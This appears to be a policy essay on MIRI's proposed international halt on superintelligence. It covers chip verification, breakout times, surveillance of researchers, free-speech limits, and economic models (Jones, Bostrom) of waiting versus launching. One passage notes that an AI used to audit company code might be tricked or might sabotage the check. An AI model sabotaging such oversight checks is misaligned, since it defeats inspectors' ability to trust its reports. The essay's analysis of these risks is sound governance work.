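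In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of MIRI describes a complete system that governments could add to existing data centres. He calls the paper a working draft of his best idea so far, and says he published it so that engineers and diplomats would point out its mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

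Inspections would need fewer people if chips could report their own activity. Some chips can already prove which software they have loaded, and Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining this feature with tamper-evident cameras and access records in one system that outsiders could check. But the government under inspection would own the chips and could spend years trying to break their security. Scher calls chips that monitor themselves the gold standard but does not think current ones are secure enough. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want chips that cannot exceed a set amount of computation or run without a licence, and concede that such hardware is not ready to deploy.

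Researchers disagree about how long the missing verification tools would take to develop. Plan A estimates one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, says that with a serious effort, governments could be able to verify what large data centres do within a few years. That effort would include installing new hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked. Both forecasts concern devices that mostly don't exist yet, and no two rival governments have tested them on each other.

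MIRI's agreement does not strictly need any of these technologies, because chips must stay off whenever inspectors cannot tell what the chips are being used for. Immature technology would therefore make the halt more disruptive but not unsafe. If inspectors had to keep many data centres off for the first year or two, people would lose some of the AI services that MIRI promises to preserve, and governments would come under pressure to accept weaker checks.

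### What a government could do with the chips it kept

MIRI's proposal would leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI. Each government would therefore keep the means to resume the race, and other governments would depend on the breakout time, the time between a country's first violation and when it has built something dangerous.

A country that openly broke the halt could move very quickly at first. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it expelled the inspectors and connected all of those chips, it could match the largest training run of 2025 in about three days. Connecting them would mean linking chips from many sites, and a single site with 100,000 chips might need two months for the same run. MIRI's policy of moving smaller clusters into large facilities makes the chips easier to monitor and switch off, but it also gives a government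 that seizes a facility more chips in one place.

Matching a 2025 training run would not produce a superintelligence, as far as anyone knows. The defector would still have to do the research that the halt had interrupted, so breakout might take weeks or many years, depending on how close existing methods are to superintelligence. The other countries would know from the first day, because the inspectors would be gone. In Gan's example, described earlier, the other countries needed about seven months of warning for the agreement to be worthwhile. An open breakout would probably give them that unless superintelligence was very near.

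A secret breakout would be slower than an open one because the cheat would have fewer chips, but it might go unnoticed until it was over. Destroying the declared chips, as some critics want, would not stop a secret breakout. It would also make hidden chips more valuable, since anyone with 100,000 of them would own the world's most powerful AI cluster. Governments would have to find the chips before they could destroy them, so destruction depends on the same search as MIRI's halt. The advantage of destruction is that a government could no longer seize a large monitored site and start training the same day.

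Countries could make an open breakout take longer without giving up AI services. Plan A would place each country's newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critical essay on the proposal. MIRI's agreement has no such rule, though the Council could use its cap on chip production to keep the monitored stock from growing.

The essay's main criticism also applies to MIRI's proposal, because monitoring only produces evidence, and officials must still decide whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. They would have little difficulty if a country had expelled its inspectors. A shortfall of 5,000 chips in a national register would be harder to judge, and a cluster of that size could exceed the Strict Threshold in a little over two days.

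## The surveillance a halt needs

Inspecting chips mostly means visiting companies and buildings. MIRI's ban on research would also require governments to watch people, because a researcher can test a better training method on hardware too small for anyone to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half of what the agreement lets people own without monitoring.

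### Who and what officials would watch

The numbers of people in the table are rough estimates by Scher and colleagues.

| Who or what | How many | What officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Unknown | Register the chips and keep them at monitored sites |
| Buyers of smaller amounts | Unknown | Make a "reasonable effort" to watch sales above one H100-equivalent |
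| Large data centres | Unknown | Monitor chip use continuously, with less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive government sites |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Unknown | Review the code and data, and approve each run |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Interview them, track their employment and place auditors in their workplaces |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 | The same, for those who work close to restricted topics |
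| Employees of the main chip companies | About a million | Monitor the companies, and individuals only if governments accept the extra cost |

Monitoring would cover people who used to work on restricted topics and people who now work on closely related ones. Officials could interview an engineer who had left an AI company years earlier and track where she works, even if they didn't suspect her of anything.

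Each government would run an agency to tell researchers the rules and punish violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. They suggest countries could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also cite a precedent for a gentler approach, an international centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work.

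### MIRI's 28 ways of checking on research

Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a research ban. He warns that some may prove undesirable. He ranks them by priority, not intrusiveness, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Measures | Whom they affect | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels; public orders from leaders to comply; teaching researchers the rules | People who choose to report | Low |
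| Monitoring chip factories and chip-design software | Chip companies | Low for individuals |
| Reviewing training code, training data and chip activity; letting chips run only approved models | Data-centre operators and their customers | Low to moderate |
| Testing models for unexplained improvement; preventing the development or spread of AI that can do AI research; securing existing methods and data | AI companies | Low to moderate |
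| Signed statements of compliance; record-keeping; registering research plans | High-risk organisations and researchers | Moderate |
| AI review of company code; resident auditors | Staff at those organisations | Moderate |
| Review before publication | Researchers in controlled fields | High |
| Monitoring software on work devices; secure offices without personal phones | High-risk staff and researchers | High |
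| Interviews; lie detectors | Researchers and officials | High |
| Screening what users type and what AI systems answer | Anyone who uses AI on monitored chips | High |
| Spying on known targets; searching for unknown ones; search warrants; sting operations | Suspects and people around them | Very high |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at exposing secret projects. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme would hardly intrude on researchers who followed the rules, but intelligence work would intrude on them, since it could include intercepting their messages and questioning people close to them.

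At known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the company broke a rule, which would protect trade secrets and employees' privacy. But someone might trick the AI, or the AI might sabotage the check, and inspectors would need proof that it had reviewed everything.

Lie detectors are harder to defend. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but he thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 researchers were breaking the ban, and a test caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag eight violators and 999 innocent people, giving investigators a pretext to look into the lives of about a tenth of the field.

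Screening conversations with AI would affect the most people. Companies already do some of this. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses they screen for, but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the screening was complete. The halt would need such screening if existing models could do much of the work of AI research, and the companies' 2026 figures suggest that models are getting closer to this.

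Scher deliberately leaves open which research would be illegal. Until governments settle that, nobody can say how many people the measures would affect. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because inspectors can check what chips are doing only if they know the chips exist. A government determined to cheat could therefore escape much of the surveillance, while law-abiding companies and academics would bear most of it.

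Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, it would fall by at least 90%. In the earlier calculation, a 90% reduction kept 16 chips from matching the 2025 frontier for 17 to 63 years. Governments might then be able to do without the harshest measures. But Scher calls the 1–10% figure speculative, and it depends on how credible enforcement is.

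### Research and publication as speech

The agreement would forbid people to do, publish, teach or fund certain research, much of which consists of mathematics and computer code. Scher expects that penalties could include prison, so a lecturer might be jailed for explaining a method to students even if nobody had used it to harm anyone.

In the United States, the First Amendment would make such a law hard to defend. Courts have let the government block a publication in advance only in exceptional cases, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

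Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

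The export controls on cryptography are a closer comparison. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping.

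Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a 1995 bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The same limit would defeat the purpose of MIRI's ban, because a researcher who publishes a better training method may intend no harm and still help everyone who reads it.

These precedents suggest that the American government could defend keeping a few specific methods secret more easily than restricting a whole field with a large public literature. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Refusing grants raises fewer constitutional problems than jailing people, but it would not stop companies that pay for their own research.

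### Who would decide what is forbidden

A division of the Technical Body would draw the boundaries of restricted research, and each member country would have a representative on it. Scher and colleagues want the division to be able to restrict other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and they mention brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Part of neuroscience could therefore become illegal. A neuroscientist could ask the division where the boundary was, but the articles on research give her no right of appeal.

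With a fixed list of banned methods, researchers would know what was illegal, but the list might miss the next important invention. A flexible definition could cover that invention but would leave people unsure what was a crime. The exemption for research on particular applications does not solve this problem. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation. MIRI's rules might have allowed that as work on an application, although it led to today's general-purpose models.

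Scher proposes that high-risk researchers register their plans in advance, which would keep honest people from breaking the law by accident. He admits that the results of research are inherently hard to predict.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a similar objection in a 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ball argues in the debate transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, that a ban based on any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want. He imagines an AI that has solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and surpassed people at law and programming. He expects something like it by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark fears.

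Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence, because a regulator could list the harms society will not accept and require companies to show that their systems were unlikely to cause them, as drug makers do. Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. He said that aviation regulators check particular parts of an aircraft, whereas a regulator for something as general as AI would probably end up with very broad powers. Established industries could use those powers as a "cudgel" against new technology, for example by demanding that AI never put anyone out of work.

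MIRI's agreement avoids much of this problem for training by limiting FLOP, which inspectors can count. But inspectors have no similar measure for telling permitted ideas from forbidden ones. Tegmark's solution doesn't help either, because it tests finished products, and researchers can't run a safety trial on a method they are forbidden to develop.

Ball also warned that a ban would create a monopoly. He argued that someone has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it can be made safe, and that only an officially approved group could do so under a ban. He called the possible result a "global governmental cartel". Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their ban would apply to governments too, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page of their book's online supplement. That answers Ball's objection while the halt lasts, but one of MIRI's suggested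 conditions for lifting it is a single, globally monitored development project, which would be much like the cartel he fears.

### Whether the powers would stay narrow

Yudkowsky and Soares call a ban on one research programme "a drop in the bucket" compared with everything else governments regulate. They point out that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and argue that a halt would not have to be more invasive for ordinary people than those treaties were, if it starts soon.

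The nuclear comparison fits chips better than research. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, and that computing power comes closest. To check on research, inspectors would have to find out what people are thinking about and writing.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the restrictions to grow. They argue that competitors can match leading AI systems within months, so a government trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to control which models companies release, then what researchers publish, and perhaps whether researchers may move abroad. New technologies would lead to the same demands, so the powers could become permanent. They ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop. MIRI sets limits for training runs and chips, though these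 can change. It sets no comparable limit for research.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This addresses the misuse of AI better than it addresses MIRI's fear of a system that outwits the people defending against it. But they also doubt that fear. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic measures based on it will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

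The best case that chip controls would be tolerable is *Astral Codex Ten*'s defence of Plan A. It compares the controls with the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories, pharmacies and doctors without creating a police state. In January 2026 the Trump administration told chip makers to verify their customers' identities, and few people noticed. But the defence covers only the hardware half of MIRI's agreement, because Plan A would require AI companies to publish their methods, while MIRI would ban them from publishing anything that advanced the field.

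Scher and colleagues say that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. This makes new monitoring more feasible, but it gives people who object to the existing surveillance no reason to accept more. The paper's precedents for the harsher measures mostly involve people who chose secret work. CIA and NSA employees accept polygraphs as a condition of their jobs, whereas most AI researchers entered an open field.

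MIRI's drafters suggest safeguards including joint international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. A researcher's own government could oversee her interview, and Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. These safeguards would help, but other parts of the agreement weaken them. The Technical Body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it learns, so notes on an interview with a Californian engineer could reach Chinese intelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest protecting confidential material with a rule that intelligence agencies use, but that rule can keep shared information even from the bodies that oversee the agencies.

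Negotiators could fix some of this by adding an independent court and making each power expire unless legislatures renewed it. These safeguards would protect people in countries whose courts can overrule the government, but would do much less in China, where courts answer to the Communist Party.

### The comparison with an unchecked race

Scher and colleagues answer fears of abuse by arguing that a race could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. This assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which MIRI thinks unlikely. The argument therefore matters most to people who expect alignment to succeed, since those who share MIRI's fear of extinction already have a stronger reason to support a halt.

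The comparison also assumes that monitoring stays narrow throughout the halt. Suppose a race had a 15% chance of ending in permanent tyranny. If the halt's powers had a 0.2% chance each year of leading to the same result, the risk over 30 years would be about 6%, and the halt would be safer. At 1% a year, the risk would be about 26%, and the race would be safer on this count. Nobody has measured either risk, but the example shows why safeguards that seem adequate for a five-year halt might not be for one that lasts decades.

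### If monitoring reached personal computers

The risk of abuse would rise sharply if governments had to monitor computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong and perhaps impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and methods keep improving.

MIRI therefore wants to monitor thousands of researchers partly so that governments never have to monitor billions of computers. This is a reasonable trade if the research ban works. If better methods leaked out anyway, governments would have to end the halt, accept a growing danger or extend the monitoring. Leaders who believed everyone's life was at stake would find it hard not to extend the monitoring.

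Plan A offers two less intrusive options, neither of which requires monitoring what people do at home. According to Astral Codex Ten, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap it and let companies trade permits, or manufacturers could redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. But graphics and AI use much of the same arithmetic, so it might be difficult to design a chip that blocks AI training without harming graphics. Scher notes that software controls on copying music and films, the closest precedent for chips that run only approved models, have a poor record.

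Capping production would also do little about the computers people already own, which would become more dangerous as methods improved. Researchers can't unlearn a method once it is public, so each leak during a halt would make later monitoring harder. MIRI accepts that a permanent halt might need draconian control, and it wants the halt to last only until people can build superintelligence safely.

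## Estimates of the economic and medical benefits given up

MIRI's halt would let people keep using existing AI but stop companies from building stronger general-purpose models. The benefits given up are whatever those models would have added. Critics who expect them to cure ageing therefore estimate a far larger loss than people who expect only somewhat better chatbots.

### What the halt keeps and what it gives up

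Existing models would go on saving people time, probably more each year, because many firms are still learning to use them. Laboratories could also train new systems for particular jobs. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 3×10^21 FLOP to train, so under the agreement a team could build its equivalent without asking permission. Scher and colleagues want to leave room for narrow AI, but ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, which is over their limit, so its makers would have needed a special licence.

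The halt would rule out a much stronger general system that could read the research literature, propose experiments and help run them in every field. Existing models already do parts of this work. Nobody knows how much of the remaining benefit specialised systems could supply instead.

Investors and chipmakers would lose a great deal of money in a halt, but adding the fall in share prices to forgone growth would count part of the loss twice. Nvidia's shares, for example, were worth about $4 trillion in 2025 because buyers expected large profits from future AI. If a halt cut that value in half, much of the $2 trillion fall would reflect lost sales of chips for the models the halt prevents, and forgone growth already includes the loss of those models.

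Idle equipment would be a more direct loss. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, the world's stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents would cost nearly $700 billion, though newer chips supply the same computing power more cheaply. Many of the chips would still run existing models, but those bought for training would be used less. A sudden stop in AI investment could also cause a recession, which would hurt people who own no shares.

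### What AI has delivered so far

AI has clearly made some tasks faster. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments. Those who could use ChatGPT finished about 40% sooner, and graders rated their work higher. Results are less consistent for harder work. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early that year, though they believed the tools had sped them up. Models have improved a great deal since both experiments.

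The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise total productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 5%, by the average saving on each task. His method leaves out new scientific discoveries, from which optimists expect most of the benefit. Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that AI could bring about a century of scientific progress in a decade.

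The difference between these forecasts compounds over a long halt. If AI would have raised economic growth from 2% to 3% a year, a 30-year halt would leave the world about a quarter poorer than it would otherwise have been. If AI would have raised growth to 10%, the same halt would leave the world with about a tenth of the output it would otherwise have had.

The best medical results so far have come from narrow AI systems. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women found that AI-supported breast screening detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. AlphaFold has saved biologists years of laboratory work, but finding a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug, and testing a drug in people takes years.

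This record supports forecasts of steady, useful gains. It gives little support to the claim that AI will soon end ageing, but it can't rule that out, because the claim is about a kind of AI that nobody has built.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, weighs growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an AI that makes incomes grow at a rate g but has a constant yearly chance, δ, of killing everyone. The planner chooses T to maximise

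e^(−δT) × u(c),

where the first part is the chance of surviving and u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consumption c. The best moment to stop is when a year of life has become worth g/δ times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they value another year of life more and another dollar less, so eventually more growth is no longer worth the danger.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total wellbeing approaches a ceiling. The table assumes 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and a year of life initially worth six times a year's consumption. The last column gives the largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth under the same assumptions.

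| γ | Years to run the AI | Total risk of extinction accepted | Consumption at the end | Risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times the start | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3 times | 8% |

Smaller gains justify little risk at any of these values. Making everyone permanently a third richer would justify a 4–5% chance of extinction, well below the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. So on economic growth alone, MIRI's position looks reasonable unless AI would make people many times richer and they would still value the extra wealth.

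If AI also reduces death rates in Jones's model, the planner accepts a much higher total risk. The gain from longer lives and the loss from early deaths are both measured in years of life, so the falling value of extra money no longer limits the benefit.

Jones also assumes that incomes stop growing when the AI stops, which exaggerates the losses from a halt. He further assumes that waiting does not make AI any safer, although making it safer is the purpose of a halt. His model is better suited to deciding whether to use a dangerous technology at all than to deciding how long to wait for a safer one.

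Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model many industries that can each adopt a productive new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Because society learns about the harm over time, the best path is usually to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries.

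Their argument supports caution about using AI, but it falls well short of justifying MIRI's halt. They are concerned about harm from misuse, and they recommend gradual adoption with no ban on development. Under a halt, people could keep learning about existing models but not about stronger ones.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a subject of academic study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now argues that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence even at a high risk. He compares launching it to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

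In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If p is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching gives a longer life on average when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

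MIRI wants to wait rather than never launch, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. In this model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed share each year while people go on dying. He derives the best number of years to wait as

t = ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r,

where p is now the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. With a 10% risk today, waiting pays only if research cuts the risk by about a fifth each year, and no rate of progress would justify waiting more than about 19 months.

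Bostrom then also assumes that people care 3% less about each successive year, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that people are reluctant to gamble with their lives. The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting waits.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
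| 0.1% | Launch now | 3 days | 1.9 years | 123 years | 294 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years | 46 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 13 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 95% and expects safety research to progress slowly should therefore want a halt of several decades, even by Bostrom's method. MIRI's leaders hold roughly those beliefs. Much of the disagreement is about the risk and the pace of research, which are assumptions in the model.

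Bostrom would also pause later than MIRI, which wants to stop before a superintelligent system exists. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because its death rate is too high. It treats an average of 40 remaining years as if one person in 40, or 2.5%, died each year, but most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. That is 0.75% of a world population of about 8.3 billion, less than a third of the rate in his model.

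The correction lengthens the best wait in his simple formula considerably. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best wait rises from zero to between four and five years at a 10% starting risk, and from eight months to about 11 years at a 20% starting risk. But even with the lower death rate, the best wait at a 10% starting risk never exceeds about six years, however fast safety research goes.

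### How much a long halt has to reduce the risk

At a death rate of 0.75% a year, about 20% of the people now alive would die during a 30-year halt. The figure is probably nearer 25%, because their death rate would rise as they aged. Suppose that superintelligence would end all death at once if it went well, and that the halt would make it completely safe. Halting and launching now would then lead to the same expected number of deaths among people alive today if launching now had a 20% chance of killing everyone.

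If some danger would remain after the halt, the halt is worthwhile when 0.8 × (1 − q) is greater than 1 − p, where p is the risk now and q is the risk after the halt. The required reduction is smaller when the current risk is higher. Someone who puts the risk at 95% should accept a 30-year halt that lowers it to just under 94%, because very few people would survive an immediate launch.

The table shows how the break-even point moves when one assumption changes. Each row assumes that the halt removes the whole risk. Unless otherwise noted, it also assumes that superintelligence ends all death and that only people now alive count.

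| Halt | Reduction needed, in percentage points | Is removing a 10% risk enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 20 | No |
| 30 years, with narrow medical AI preventing a quarter of deaths | 16 | No |
| 30 years, if superintelligence would add only 20 years to each life | 7 | Yes |
| 5 years | 4 | Yes |
| 30 years, also counting as many future people as are alive now | 10 | Borderline |
| 30 years, also counting 100 billion future people | 1.5 | Yes |

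The third row counts years of life. With a halt, everyone lives their remaining 40 years, and the 80% who outlast the halt get 20 more, for an average of 56. Launching now gives 60 years if it goes well, so it is better only if the risk is below about 7%.

MIRI claims that a 10% risk justifies a halt and that the halt may have to last decades. These claims don't fit together if superintelligence would end death and only people now alive count. Under those assumptions, removing a 10% risk would justify at most 14 years of waiting, and the best wait in Bostrom's model is less than half that. The claims fit together much better if the medical gains would be modest or if future people count.

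Short halts are much easier to justify, even on the narrow count. In Gan's model, a safety regime that adds about 12 months of delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Those figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, but the delay would be worthwhile even if the true benefit were a thirtieth as large. Scher and colleagues also think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they fear it would not be enough.

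The later years of a long halt are harder to justify, because each leads to at least as many deaths as the first, and the easiest safety work has probably been done by then. For people alive today, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by at least about 0.75% of its current value.

That standard is lower if humanity's whole future counts. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the yearly improvement in safety with the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first. If that chance is 0.1%, a year's wait has to improve the odds of a safe launch by only 0.1% to be worthwhile. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

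### Whether the benefits are only postponed

Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they deny that the only options are to gamble on superintelligence now or give up its benefits forever. They accept that patients would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed, but answer that the superintelligence people would actually build soon would kill those patients along with everyone else.

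This answer is complete if launching soon would almost certainly kill everyone. It is much weaker if the risk is 10%, because a launch would then have a 90% chance of saving those patients. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the US Food and Drug Administration for deaths caused by delaying good drugs, so they can hardly treat deaths from a delayed cure as irrelevant.

They also argue that sick people have better options than superintelligence. Researchers could speed up work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from narrow AI. Hospitals could preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. Nobody has revived a person this way. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought there was at least a decent chance that existing preservation methods were good enough, but noted that almost nobody signs up.

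Medical research is the more promising substitute. One commenter complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail without estimating the chance that biotechnology would extend lives in the next few decades. Bostrom agrees that life-extending biotechnology would make a longer wait sensible. He says that if he were confident it would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years. People would face no more risk of death over those 50 years than they now face in less than ten.

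Bostrom points out that progress in extending lives has been slow. He hopes AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, and takes this as another reason to pause later rather than sooner. But he doubts that near-human systems would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of people. MIRI could reduce the medical benefits lost to its halt by licensing large biological models freely and pressing governments to fund the research, though this would do less for people who are already old.

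Humanity as a whole could still get the benefits later, as long as the halt ends. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of the book's supplement, says the halt should end. However, an 80-year-old would usually die before a cure delayed by 30 years arrived.

### Who counts and who decides

Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live through a delay. He thinks that if governments gave extra weight to the worst off, they should move faster than his main results suggest. He acknowledges that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, though younger people may want an earlier one for their parents.

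Critics mostly object that his calculation leaves out future generations. One commenter argued that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies AI risk, objected that a count of healthy years misses other things existing people want, such as for the world not to end. Another commenter feared that a badly aligned superintelligence could leave many people in permanent servitude, which would be worse than dying.

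Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments act much more as if they serve current citizens than as if they serve all possible future ones. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* likewise objects to judging AI by a moral framework that people don't use for housing, medicine or war. But governments can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether any exist, and their plans for storing nuclear waste suggest that they are not indifferent.

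The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that the decision to build superintelligence does not belong to whoever calculates its risks and benefits. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure.

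A halt would also impose a risk on people without their consent, since some would die waiting. Existing polls do not show what they would choose. The CBS pollsters, for example, did not ask how many years people would be willing to wait, or what they would want if they were already ill.

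## When and how the halt would end

If governments never lifted the halt, people would lose the benefits of superintelligence permanently rather than for a few decades. MIRI wants the halt to end, but its proposed agreement has unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting the restrictions remain open to debate.

### What each proposal waits for

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems in their field over several years. There would need to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. They would also need a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously.

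In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to wait until biotechnology has made some researchers much more intelligent. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement from October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a call to delay superintelligence until then, but 2040 is not a deadline. Companies in the scenario have to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. One of the scenario's authors explains that if alignment took longer than the scenario assumes, the same events would stretch over more years. If AI systems proved harder to control, governments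 would have to pause at a lower level of ability.

None of these texts settles how much evidence would be enough, so the table lists the most obvious signs that a condition had been met.

| Proposal | Condition | Who would judge it | How people could observe it | What happens if it is never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | A successful record in alignment, consensus on methods, controls on misuse, a monitored project | The Executive Council, by consensus | Predictions about AI models that come true; surveys of researchers; inspections | The halt continues until the agreement fails |
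| Yudkowsky and Soares | Much more intelligent researchers | Not stated | Tests of those researchers, and whether their forecasts come true | Monitoring eventually fails |
| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Scientists and the public, through no named body | Surveys and polls | The prohibition stays |
| Plan A | Control of AI up to about the level of top human experts, then a solution to alignment | Regulators who review safety cases | Safety cases and published research | The pause comes earlier or lasts longer |

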